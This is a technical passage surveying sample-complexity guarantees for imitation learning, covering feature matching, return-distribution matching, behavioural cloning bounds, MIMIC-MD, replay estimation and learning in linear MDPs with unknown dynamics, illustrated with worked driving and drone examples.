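For any reward, at least one policy in the mix is as good as the mix, since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Which policy that is depends on the unknown reward weights. In the mix that beats the careless expert, for example, the patient driver gains nothing if only speed counts, and the hasty driver gains nothing if only collisions count. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer inspect the policies and choose one, but this requires some of the human judgement about rewards that the method was meant to avoid.

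Individual episodes of a mixed policy may not resemble any of the expert's. Suppose a trip has two legs, and on each leg the driver takes either the motorway or a back road. The features count the legs driven on each type of road. The expert always takes the motorway first and a back road second, for totals of (1, 1). A mixed policy that takes the motorway for both legs on half of its trips, and back roads for both legs on the other half, has the same expected totals, even though none of its trips combines the two types of road as the expert's always do. Syed notes that even algorithms designed to mimic an expert do not aim to reproduce its exact behavior.

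Syed and colleagues show how to convert any mixed policy into a stationary one, which chooses its action from the current state alone. If policy j has probability λ_j and occupancy measure x_j, the stationary policy is

π̂(a|s) = Σ_j λ_j x_j(s,a) / Σ_a′ Σ_j λ_j x_j(s,a′).

The conversion works because a nonnegative vector is an occupancy measure exactly when the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted transitions into it. These conditions are linear, so the average of several occupancy measures also satisfies them. The new policy has the same occupancy measure as the mix, so it also has the same feature expectations and the same expected return under every reward. On the two-leg trip, the new policy tosses a coin at the start of each leg.

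### Equal expected returns with unequal risks

Suppose each motorway leg saves 20 minutes, and the passenger misses a train unless the trip saves at least 20 minutes. The reward is the number of motorway legs.

| Driver | Chance of 0, 1 or 2 motorway legs | Mean | Variance | Chance of missing the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed policy | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
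| Stationary version | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three have an imitation gap of zero. Converting the mix to a stationary policy halves the variance here, but in other cases the conversion can increase it. For example, a mix of "motorway, then back road" and "back road, then motorway" always saves 20 minutes, while its stationary version again tosses a coin for each leg and misses a quarter of the trains.

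*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* proposes matching the expert's whole distribution of returns. It measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The mixed policy is at distance 1 from the expert, and its stationary version is at distance 1/2. If the distance is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε, the averages over the worst tenth of outcomes by at most 10ε, and the variances by at most 4Hε.

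Matching the distribution may require memory. In the paper's example, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1 from a state that does not record the first. The expert chooses the second reward so that the total is always 1. Any policy that depends only on the state and time step gets a total of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 or 2 otherwise, so its distance from the expert is 1/2. The paper therefore lets the policy also depend on the reward collected so far, and rounds rewards to a grid to limit the number of possible running totals.

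With known dynamics and a known reward, on the order of (H²/ε²) log(1/δ) demonstrations are enough, regardless of the number of states. This is the same order as for estimating one feature's total, since a known reward turns each demonstration into a single number. The result does not hold when error is measured in total variation, which treats returns of 1 and 1.01 as entirely different outcomes. In one of the paper's problems, with S states, every learner has an expected total variation error of at least 0.18 even after (S−1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations, which is almost a billion for 11 states and 10 steps.

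Assuming a known reward gives up the main advantage of feature matching, which is that it doesn't need one. For unknown rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the paper shows that about SAH³/ε² demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every such reward at once. Here A is the number of actions. Finding a policy that matches all these distributions is computationally much harder. The paper assumes a solver for this problem and leaves open whether an efficient one exists.

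## Lower bounds, and faster rates when expert actions are observed

Almost all the bounds so far require a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number required. In general, a learner cannot avoid this if it observes only states or features. If it also observes the expert's actions, about 1/ε demonstrations are often enough, but the learner has to copy those actions, which plain feature matching does not always do.

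### When the learner sees only features

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, by Moulin, Neu and Viano, proves a lower bound using a problem with two states, X and Y, each with its own indicator feature. Both states are equally likely at the start. From Y, every action leads to X with probability (1−γ)/γ, which is roughly 1/H. From X, every action leads to Y with the same probability, except for one special action that makes leaving slightly less likely. The reward is either W_max in X and 0 in Y, or the reverse. The expert always takes the special action if X is the state with reward W_max, and never takes it if Y is.

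The learner knows the dynamics exactly, which is worth at least as much as unlimited practice in the environment. It only has to decide whether to take the special action, and its only clue is how often the expert is in X. That share is 1/2 + Δ in the first case and exactly 1/2 in the second. The wrong decision costs about HW_maxΔ in return, so a loss of ε corresponds to Δ = ε/(HW_max). Telling a fair coin from one with bias Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses, so every algorithm needs on the order of

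W_max²H²/ε²

expert samples. The same paper's algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

With γ = 0.99, W_max = 1 and ε = 1, the special action lowers the chance of leaving X from 1.01% to 0.95% per step, and the expert who uses it spends 51% of the discounted time in X. The learner needs about 27,000 samples to decide correctly 95% of the time. If it also saw the expert's actions, ten samples would almost always be enough, because about half of them come from X and any one of those is enough to identify the expert.

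The samples in the theorem are single states drawn from the occupancy measure. A learner that watched whole runs, each stopping at random after H steps on average, would also see how often the expert leaves X. In this problem, each run contains about 4.5 times as much information as a single state, measured by the relative entropy between the two cases, so the number of runs required still grows as W_max²H²/ε².

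Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations contain no actions either, so the dependence of their guarantee on ε cannot be improved in general. An exception is a problem with known dynamics in which each action leads to a different next state, because the learner can then infer the expert's actions from consecutive states and copy them.

### Copying a deterministic expert

Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that the state and the step together determine its action. A learner can then copy the action after seeing it once, so behavioural cloning can lose reward only by reaching a state that no demonstration visited at that step.

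*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to bound the loss in problems with S states, episodes of length H and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. If the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p, all m demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1−p)^m. The probability that they miss it and a new episode visits it is p(1−p)^m, which is at most 1/(em) for any p, where e ≈ 2.718. Summing over the states shows that the expert is in an unseen state at any given step with probability at most S/(em).

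The clone behaves exactly like the expert until it first enters an unseen state. After that, it can lose at most the rest of the episode. Adding up the possible losses over all H steps gives an expected loss of at most

SH(H+1)/(2em).

A tolerance of ε thus requires on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations.

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that no learner can improve on this order if it doesn't know the dynamics. In the problem they use to prove this, the expert's action leads to a fresh draw from the starting distribution, and every other action leads to a dead end. Most states have probability 1/(m+1), so each has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the demonstrations at a given step. A learner that reaches a state missing from the demonstrations at that step has to guess the action, and if it guesses wrong, it gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

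Letting the learner query the expert during m episodes of its own doesn't help here. Once it departs from the expert's action, it gets stuck in the dead end and learns nothing more, so it does best to follow the expert and collect ordinary demonstrations. Knowing the dynamics would help a great deal, as it does in Xu and colleagues' problems with dead ends.

### When matching departs from a known action

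Matching can also do much worse than cloning, because the learner may take wrong actions to reproduce a chance frequency, as in Xu and colleagues' example with ten demonstrations. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drone whose demonstrations happen to include unusually many flights through trees.

The proof uses a problem with two states, the field and the trees. The drone starts in either with equal probability, and only its first action matters because it then stays where it lands. The expert's action, green, leads to the field or the trees with equal probability. A red action, available in the trees, always keeps the drone there. From the second step onward, the drone earns a reward of 1 per step in the field and 0 in the trees.

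Let H = 100, and suppose that 55 of 100 demonstrations end up in the trees, as at least that many will in about 18% of samples. If a learner that starts in the trees takes the red action a fifth of the time, its chance of ending up there is

0.25 + 0.5(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.55,

which exactly matches the recorded frequency. Its return falls from 49.5 to 44.55. Cloning would lose nothing, because the demonstrations show the green action in both starting states.

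The learner takes the red action even if its features record actions as well as states. Taking it adds at most 0.2 to the sum of absolute differences at the first step but removes 0.1 at each of the 99 later steps. Samples with too many flights over the field don't offset the loss, because no action makes the field more likely than green does. The typical sampling error is proportional to 1/√m, and the learner loses a proportional amount of reward at nearly every step. Swamy and colleagues prove that for H of at least 4, the loss is of order H/√m with a probability that does not shrink as m grows.

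The upper bound for plain matching in problems with S states, H√(S/m), therefore has the right dependence on H and m. The lower bound applies to plain matching but not to every learner. Even a matching learner can avoid the red action if it knows that time in the field is good and uses Syed and Schapire's one-sided objective, because the red action only lowers its margin over the expert.

### Combining copying with matching

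MIMIC-MD, an algorithm in the 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues, copies the expert where it can and matches frequencies elsewhere. It requires known dynamics and a deterministic expert. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves. Among the policies that copy the expert at every state and step in the first half, it chooses the one that best matches the second half. It compares only the parts of trajectories after they have entered a state that the first half missed, because the learner and the expert behave identically before that point.

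This restriction reduces the noise because the compared parts are rare. By step t, the expert has entered an unseen state with probability of order St/m. Estimating a distribution with total probability q over S states from m samples gives an error of order √(Sq/m). With q = St/m, the error at step t is of order S√t/m, and summing over the episode gives

SH^(3/2)/m.

When the ordinary matching bound H√(S/m) is smaller, that bound applies instead. The 2020 paper left open whether MIMIC-MD could run efficiently, because the algorithm's optimization involved polynomials of degree H. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) rewrote the optimization as a convex program that can be solved in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

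Replay estimation, the method of Swamy and colleagues, extends the idea to problems where states rarely repeat exactly. The learner trains a clone on half of the demonstrations, along with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how reliably the clone predicts the expert's action in each state. It then runs the clone many times in a simulator and weights each step by the product of the confidence scores up to that step. The other half of the demonstrations supplies the remaining weight, and an ordinary matching algorithm then matches the combined estimate.

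In the drone problem, the clone has learned the green action in both starting states, so every simulated run can be used in full. A million runs estimate the chance of ending in the trees as 0.5, with a standard error of 0.0005. Matching this estimate loses at most about 0.05 in a typical case, compared with 4.95 for matching the original sample. The simulator removes the environment's randomness from the estimate, but it cannot supply unobserved actions.

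With suitable confidence scores, the loss in problems with finitely many states is of order min(SH^(3/2)/m, H√(S/m)), up to logarithmic factors. Training both a clone and a matching learner and picking the better one doesn't achieve this rate. Swamy and colleagues construct a problem that begins with a coin toss between a task that is hard for cloning and one that is hard for matching, so both learners do badly.

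### The limits with known dynamics

The horizon factor H^(3/2) is unavoidable once there are at least three states. Rajaraman and colleagues explain why with a four-state problem. From state 1, the agent moves to state 2 with probability 1/m at each step. In state 2, a red action leads permanently to state 3 and a blue action leads permanently to state 4. Each step in state 3 earns a reward of 1. The expert is deterministic, but its choice between red and blue varies from step to step without a pattern.

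At about 37% of the steps, no demonstration shows what the expert does in the second state. These unobserved choices make the probability that the expert is in the third state at step t uncertain by order √t/m. An early choice affects every later step, so the errors accumulate and the expert's return is uncertain by order H^(3/2)/m.

This uncertainty matters because the true reward could be r or 1 − r. To do nearly as well as the expert under both, the learner must have a return under r that is neither much lower nor much higher than the expert's. If the third state were known to be good, the learner could always take the red action and do at least as well as the expert.

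Assuming that the expert is optimal rules out many such pairs of rewards. Under this assumption, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss in the four-state problem to order H/m, up to logarithms. For any problem with three states and a reward only at the last step, another algorithm, MIMIC-MIXTURE, achieves a loss of order 1/m, up to logarithms. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can guarantee better than order √H/m on these three-state problems. When the dynamics are unknown, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

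The table lists the results for problems with S states, omitting constants and logarithms. They all assume a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and they allow actions to differ between steps.

| Learner | Dynamics | Expected or typical loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Unknown | At most SH²/m | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 |
| Any learner, even with expert queries | Unknown | At least SH²/m in some problem | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 |
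| Plain matching | Known | At most H√(S/m) | Swamy and colleagues |
| Plain matching | Known | At least H/√m in some problem with S = 2 | Swamy and colleagues |
| MIMIC-MD | Known | At most min(H√(S/m), SH^(3/2)/m) | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 |
| Any learner | Known | At least SH/m in some problem | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 |
| Any learner | Known | At least H^(3/2)/m in some problem, if S ≥ 3 and m ≥ 6H | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2021 |

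Setting the bounds equal shows that MIMIC-MD's faster rate gives a smaller bound than the ordinary matching rate once m exceeds SH, and that cloning has a smaller bound than plain matching once m exceeds SH². For H = 100, these thresholds are 100 and 10,000 demonstrations per state. With S = 20, all constants set to 1, and a largest possible return of 100, the bounds on the loss are as follows.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Plain matching | MIMIC-MD |
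|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Cloning and plain matching need the same number of demonstrations to guarantee a loss of 1, the reward of a single step, whatever S and H are. Plain matching needs fewer than cloning when the tolerated loss is larger, and more when it is smaller. MIMIC-MD is at least as good as either throughout the table, but the lower bounds leave room for improvement. For 20 states and H = 100, the larger of the two known-dynamics lower bounds is 2,000/m, whereas MIMIC-MD's upper bound is 20,000/m.

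### The linear version

For problems with too many states to list, Swamy and colleagues give a bound in terms of the number of features, d:

H^(3/2) d^(5/4)/m.

Linearity here is a condition on the expert's policy. At each step, the expert must take the action that maximizes a weighted sum of d features of the state and action, with weights that may change from step to step. An expert that is optimal for a reward linear in the same features does not generally meet this condition, because the best action depends on later consequences that the features may not describe. It does in a linear MDP, where long-term values are linear in the features.

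The result also assumes that the learner has a simulator or knows the dynamics, and that its class of rewards contains the true one. It further requires the clone to recover the expert's weights from m demonstrations to within an error of order d/m, which is stricter than predicting most actions correctly. Swamy and colleagues show that this is possible for linear scores if the distribution of states is sufficiently regular.

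The last assumption limits how often the expert's two best actions nearly tie. The margin in a state is the best action's score minus the second-best action's score. The probability of a margin below η must be at most 1 − e^(−μη), which is about μη when η is small. The learner can then fully trust the clone in states where its margin is too large for an error in the weights to change the action. It relies on the original demonstrations in the remaining states, which make up a share of order μLd/m, where L limits how fast the scores change with the weights.

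Multiplying the ordinary matching error by the square root of this share, and by another √H because mistakes accumulate over the episode, gives a loss of order

H^(3/2) √(μLd log N_R)/m,

where N_R is the effective number of rewards, as in Li and colleagues' bound. For linear rewards, the expression is of order H^(3/2)d√(μL)/m. The published power of 5/4 corresponds to μL growing as √d. The linear version then overtakes ordinary matching at about m = Hd^(3/2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For H = 100 and 64 features, that is about 51,000 demonstrations.

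### Where the quadratic dependence comes from

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that compounding errors do not have to give cloning a factor of H². Errors compound when one mistake takes the learner into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. This is the usual explanation for the factor, but the factor depends on whether the learner uses the same policy at every step or has to learn a separate one for each.

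For deterministic policies, a short argument is enough. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy. For each candidate, let ρ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert episode. A candidate agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1−ρ)^m, which is at most e^(−ρm). By the union bound, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations has

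ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/m.

The learner and the expert take the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is also the chance of a disagreement when the learner chooses the actions. If total reward lies between 0 and R, an episode with a disagreement loses at most R, however many mistakes follow the first. The expected loss is therefore at most R log(|Π|/δ)/m.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with a constant of 8, for cloning that minimizes the logarithmic loss. Minimizing this loss is the standard training method, and it maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions. Their theorem also allows candidate policies that randomize their actions.

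With rewards of up to 1 per step, R = H. If each of S states has A possible actions and the policy is the same at every step, then log|Π| = S log A and the loss grows only linearly with H. If the policy can differ at every step, log|Π| is H times as large, so the loss again grows with H². For S = 20, A = 2, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1, the short argument gives a requirement of about 1,700 demonstrations in the first case and 139,000 in the second.

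The older lower bound remains correct because its expert can act differently at every step. If that expert used the same policy at every step, each demonstration would give H chances to see a rare state, and a state with probability 1/m would appear about H times across all m demonstrations. The known-dynamics lower bound of H^(3/2)/m also relies on an expert whose policy changes between steps. When the policy stays the same, cloning's bound of order SH log A/m can be smaller than MIMIC-MD's SH^(3/2)/m, even though cloning uses no knowledge of the dynamics.

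Foster and colleagues also prove that the linear dependence on H is optimal in general. In a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every learner loses on the order of H/m, even if it knows the dynamics, can query the expert and never loses more than one step's reward from a single wrong action. Queries can still help when each step needs its own policy and the expert could recover from mistakes while losing little reward. DAgger is a method in which the expert labels states that the learner visits. If one wrong action loses at most μ_rec in reward, a version of DAgger replaces the factor H in cloning's bound with μ_rec, up to logarithmic factors.

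Cloning is not better than feature matching for every problem, because its bound depends on how many policies the learner must consider, whereas the bound for matching depends on the rewards it must cover. Suppose there are 1,000 states, two actions and a single policy for all 100 steps, while the reward depends on three features with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1. At a tolerance of 10, the short argument gives a bound of about 7,000 demonstrations for cloning, compared with 958 for matching in the maximum norm. At a tolerance of 1, the bounds are about 69,600 for cloning and 95,750 for matching. Adding states would raise the bounds for cloning but not those for matching, provided that the learner can still plan well enough to match the estimate.

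### Experts that act at random

A single observed action no longer settles what to do if the expert chooses at random. Foster and colleagues then bound the loss, up to constants, by

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/m) + R log m · log(|Π|/δ)/m.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its expected return. It is the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the average squared change in expected return when the expert chooses an action. For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the second term, which shrinks faster, remains.

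If the two drivers who choose lanes at random receive a reward of 1 for each step in the right lane on a 100-step trip, σ² is 2,500 for the driver who tosses one coin per trip and 25 for the driver who chooses again at every step. The first term therefore requires 100 times as many demonstrations for the first driver at the same tolerance. Foster and colleagues show that this dependence on the variance is necessary in general, even for learners that can query the expert. In the worst case σ² is of order H², so the requirement is again of order H²/ε², even when the same policy is used at every step.

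An earlier bound appears to contradict this but is compatible with it, because it averages over all possible sets of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that copying the recorded action frequencies has an expected loss of order SH² log m/m, even for an expert that acts at random. Suppose 45 of 100 trips by the first driver are in the right lane, so that the clone chooses that lane 45% of the time and loses 5 in expected return. Another sample with 55 such trips would produce a clone that gains 5, and the two cancel in the average. A guarantee that has to hold for most individual samples cannot rely on this cancellation.

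The variance in Foster and colleagues' bound, σ², excludes randomness in the environment. A deterministic driver in unpredictable traffic has σ² = 0, although the return may vary widely from trip to trip. Li and colleagues' bound uses the full variance of the expert's return, σ_E², so its 1/ε² term remains for this driver. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order σ_E²/ε² demonstrations when total reward is at most 1. For experts that act at random, their upper bound exceeds this lower bound only by a factor of log N_R and smaller logarithmic terms.

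Li and colleagues' comparison of results up to 2025 includes one matching method with a 1/ε rate, by Xu and co-authors. This method needs SH^(3/2)/ε demonstrations, the same as MIMIC-MD, and does not require the dynamics to be known in advance, but it still requires finitely many states and a deterministic expert. All the compared matching methods for linear MDPs and more general classes need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations.

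## Guarantees when the environment's dynamics are unknown

The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations without knowing the dynamics, by averaging over demonstrations. To match those expectations, however, a planner needs the transition probabilities to find a good policy for given weights, and the learner needs them to compute the feature expectations of its own policies. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to find out how the environment behaves, either from the demonstrations or by acting in the environment.

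A guarantee then involves two quantities, the number of demonstrations and the number of episodes of interaction. Demonstrations take the expert's time, while in interactions the learner tries its own policies and sees the resulting states but no reward. The two numbers can differ greatly. For problems with S states and A actions, Xu and co-authors' method needs on the order of SH^(3/2)/ε demonstrations and S²AH³/ε² episodes of interaction, according to the comparison in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, by Moulin, Neu and Viano. With 20 states, two actions, H = 10, ε = 1 and all constants set to 1, that is about 630 demonstrations and 800,000 episodes.

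### Learning the dynamics from the demonstrations

Syed and Schapire sketch a method that doesn't require interacting with the environment. The learner estimates transition probabilities from how often each action in each state led to each next state in the demonstrations. These estimates are reliable only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. For every other pair, the learner assumes that the action leads to an artificial "dead state". If every feature takes its lowest possible value there, no reward function covered by the guarantee makes the dead state attractive, because the feature weights are nonnegative.

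The resulting model is pessimistic. It can greatly underestimate a policy's return but only slightly overestimate it, because its only large error is replacing an unknown future with the worst possible one. The expert rarely uses the state-action pairs that lead to the dead state, so its return is almost the same in the model as in reality. A policy that does at least as well as the expert in the model therefore does nearly as well as the expert in reality.

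Syed and Schapire state that this adds only an error of order ε to their bound, provided that the number of demonstrations is at least of order

(S³A/(8ε³)) ln(S³A/(δε)) + SA ln(2SA/δ).

The cubes in the bound come from having to estimate transitions even for state-action pairs the expert rarely visits. Estimating a distribution over S next states accurately enough takes on the order of S²/ε² visits to a pair. Since there may be up to SA rarely visited pairs, the learner can ignore one only if the expert visits it with probability below about ε/(SA). Collecting S²/ε² visits to a pair with that probability takes about S³A/ε³ demonstrations. For 20 states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the full bound is about 30 million. It therefore depends on the number of states, which feature matching was attractive largely for avoiding. The demonstrations must also record actions, which the rest of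 Syed and Schapire's method does not need.

The method helps little if the expert is deterministic. The frequently visited pairs then include at most one action per state, and every other action leads to the dead state, so the learner can do no better in the model than copy the expert. Behavioural cloning does the same with far fewer demonstrations. The game value v*, the improvement that Syed and Schapire guarantee over a poor expert, must also be defined in the pessimistic model, where it is about zero for a deterministic expert even if a much better policy exists in the real environment. A stochastic expert is more useful because the learner can compare several observed actions and keep the better ones.

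### One learner for the weights and one for the policy

Recent methods let the learner interact with the environment. Their guarantees come from splitting the imitation gap into two parts and using a separate algorithm to keep each part small. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) adapts this split from earlier work by Shani and co-authors on problems with finitely many states.

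Suppose the learner runs n rounds. In round j it has weights w_j and a policy π_j. Adding and subtracting w_j in the imitation gap under the true weights w gives

Σ_j w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)) = Σ_j w_j·(μ_E − μ(π_j)) + Σ_j (w − w_j)·(μ_E − μ(π_j)).

The first sum on the right is the regret of a policy learner, or how much less it earns than the expert when the reward in round j is w_j·φ. The second sum is the regret of a weight learner, which tries to choose weights that make the policy's gap to the expert at least as large as it is under the true weights. If both sums grow more slowly than n, the average gap goes to zero. An equal mix of the n policies has exactly this average gap.

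The expert is again the patient driver, with totals (0, 10, 5), and the true weights are (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose the first round's weights are (0, 0, 1), which reward only speed, and the policy learner responds with the hasty driver (1, 0, 10). The policy learner beats the expert by 5 under these weights, so its regret is −5. Under the true weights, the expert beats the policy learner by 2.5, so the weight learner's regret is 2.5 − (−5) = 7.5. The weight learner then moves its weights in the direction of the expert's totals minus the policy learner's, (−1, 10, −5), so the next round gives more weight to the right lane and less to speed.

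The weight learner's regret is easy to bound. Let g_j be the estimated version of μ_E − μ(π_j), and suppose the weight learner adds αg_j to its weights and projects the result back onto the allowed set. Projection cannot increase the distance to w, which is in the set, so

‖w_{j+1} − w‖² ≤ ‖w_j − w‖² − 2α(w − w_j)·g_j + α²‖g_j‖².

Summing over the rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves

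Σ_j (w − w_j)·g_j ≤ ‖w_1 − w‖²/(2α) + (α/2) Σ_j ‖g_j‖².

If the weights have length at most W_max and each feature vector has length at most B, the best choice of α makes the average regret at most 4BW_maxH/√n. For B = W_max = 1, H = 10 and ε = 1, about 1,600 rounds are enough to bring this bound below ε.

Replacing the true feature expectations with estimates adds two errors. The learner can estimate its own feature expectations from a single sampled state per round, because it draws a new sample each time and the noise averages out. But it uses the same estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations in every round, so an error there can add as much as 2W_max‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖ to the average gap, no matter how many rounds the learner runs. The two errors therefore lead to separate requirements.

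The policy learner has the harder task. Because the expert's policy is unknown, the learner's regret bound must hold against every fixed policy at once, even when the rewards change in response to the learner's earlier choices. This would be simple if the dynamics were known, because an exact planner given w_j never has positive regret, as in Syed and Schapire's algorithm. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner must explore, and this exploration accounts for almost all of the required interaction with the environment.

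### What a linear MDP adds to a linear reward

A linear reward implies nothing about how actions affect future states. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in the features too:

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·m(s′),

where m is an unknown function that assigns a vector to each next state. For any policy π, let V^π(s) be its expected return from state s, and Q^π(s,a) its expected return if it first takes action a there. Then

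Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w + γ Σ_{s′} φ(s,a)·m(s′)V^π(s′) = φ(s,a)·(w + γ Σ_{s′} m(s′)V^π(s′)).

The bracket does not depend on s or a, so with d features the action values of any policy are determined by d unknown numbers. The learner can estimate these numbers by least squares, and its observations in one state help it estimate action values in other states with similar features. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property in games with several agents, where each agent treats the others as part of its environment.

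This assumption is much stronger than assuming a linear reward. Features of the state alone, like Abbeel and Ng's lane and distance features, cannot satisfy it unless actions have no effect, because the transition formula would not include the action. With three features, every next-state distribution would have to be a combination of the same three functions. That is implausible for a road where the next state includes the positions of all the other cars.

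Moulin, Neu and Viano therefore allow separate features for the reward and the dynamics, and d counts both. In a problem with finitely many states, a designer can always satisfy the assumption by adding one indicator feature for each state-action pair, but this makes d at least SA. So d in an interaction bound can be much larger than the number of reward features. The demonstrations need to record only the reward features.

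### Bounds for linear MDPs

The policy learner in these methods explores optimistically. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, which is larger where it has less data, so that it tries less familiar actions and learns about them. For a feature vector φ the bonus is β√(φ·Λ⁻¹φ), where β is a constant and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. If the features are one indicator per state-action pair, the bonus is β/√(1 + n), where n is the number of visits to the pair. Syed and Schapire's pessimistic model instead keeps the learner close to the data, which makes sense when the learner cannot collect more.

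An earlier method for discounted linear MDPs avoided the exploration problem by assuming that every policy the learner tries visits all directions of the feature space. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher point out that a deterministic policy with indicator features easily violates this. Their first algorithm does not need this assumption and uses on the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) demonstrations and d³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) interactions. Each interaction is one state-action pair drawn from the current policy's occupancy measure. Drawing a pair requires a fresh run, so the number of time steps is larger by a factor of about H.

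The fourth power of ε arises because the learner collects a new batch of samples for every policy update. It collects each batch with its current policy and estimates that policy's action values from that batch alone. Bringing the regret below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, and each update needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to be accurate enough. Reusing old batches would save samples, but the value estimates would then depend on the data in a complicated way, and the standard method of controlling this dependence makes the bound depend on the numbers of states and actions again.

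For episodes of fixed length H, the same authors reduce the interactions to d³H⁴/ε² episodes, with dH²/ε² demonstrations, by changing the order of moves. The weight learner chooses its next weights first, so the policy learner can plan greedily for a known reward, using the data from all earlier episodes. If the policy learner had to choose a policy before the weights were known, its regret could grow in proportion to n. This approach doesn't carry over to discounted problems, which have no last step from which to plan backwards. The algorithm for discounted problems builds each value estimate on the previous round's, so its policies have to change slowly, whereas greedy policies can change abruptly.

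Moulin, Neu and Viano achieve the 1/ε² rate for discounted problems as well. Their learner needs d³H^(9/2)/ε² episodes in addition to its W_max²H²/ε² expert samples. Bonuses can compound and make value estimates grow without limit. To prevent this, they add an artificial "heaven" state, which pays the maximum reward forever, and assume that each action leads there with a probability that increases with its bonus. This probability is close to 1 for a barely explored action, so the action's value estimate is close to the largest possible return and cannot exceed it by much. For a well-explored action, the probability is close to 0, so the artificial state has little effect on the estimate.

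The table omits logarithms and constants. The last column sets d = 64, H = 10, ε = 1 and W_max = 1.

| Result | Setting | Expert data | Interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher | Discounted | d/((1−γ)²ε²) | d³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) | 26 trillion |
| Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher | Finite horizon | dH²/ε² | d³H⁴/ε² | 2.6 billion |
| Moulin, Neu and Viano | Discounted | W_max²H²/ε² | d³H^(9/2)/ε² | 8.3 billion |
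| Lower bounds, Moulin, Neu and Viano | Discounted, features only | W_max²H²/ε² | dH²/ε² | 6,400 |

The first two rows count whole demonstrations, and the last two count single feature vectors from the expert. The factor d in the first two rows comes from the same conversion to the Euclidean norm as in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Moulin, Neu and Viano avoid this conversion.

Their interaction bound is also looser than their analysis requires. The regret bound for the policy learner gives d³H³/ε² plus dH^(9/2) log A/ε², and the stated theorem merges the two terms into one that is larger than either. In the example, the sum is about 260 million episodes for a small number of actions, while the merged term is 8.3 billion. They did not try to optimize the powers of d and H, and they expect that others can reduce them.

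### How much interaction is unavoidable

The lower bound of dH²/ε² episodes holds even if the learner knows the expert's feature expectations exactly. Its proof uses a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0. In the bad state, all actions have the same effect. In the good state, every action moves to the bad state with probability about 1/H, except for one action with a slightly lower probability, which the expert always takes. The features identify only the state, so the learner can tell which state is good but not which action the expert takes there.

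If the special action lowers the risk by Δ, using it raises the return by order H²Δ, so a tolerance of ε corresponds to Δ of order ε/H². To detect a difference of Δ in an event with probability 1/H, the learner has to try an action on the order of (1/H)/Δ² = H³/ε² times. An episode allows about H tries, so each action needs on the order of H²/ε² episodes. The problem is a linear MDP with d = 2 + 2A, so testing every action takes on the order of dH²/ε² episodes.

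A learner that sees only features therefore cannot do without interaction when the dynamics are unknown, no matter how many demonstrations it has.

### When a known reward is not enough

A simple reward does not guarantee that a learner will need little interaction when the dynamics are complicated. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that a learner can need a number of rounds proportional to S/ε, even if it knows the reward function exactly, may query the expert at every state it visits, and faces episodes of only two steps.

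The problem in their proof is equivalent to driving in a town with N + 1 junctions. Each trip starts at a junction, where the driver turns left or right. One turn leads to that junction's destination, with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a dead end, with a reward of 0. The learner can tell destinations from dead ends, but knows which turn leads where only at the first junction, where most trips start. The correct turn at each junction is independent of the others. Each of the other N junctions is the starting point with probability q = 4ε/N, where ε is at most 1/4.

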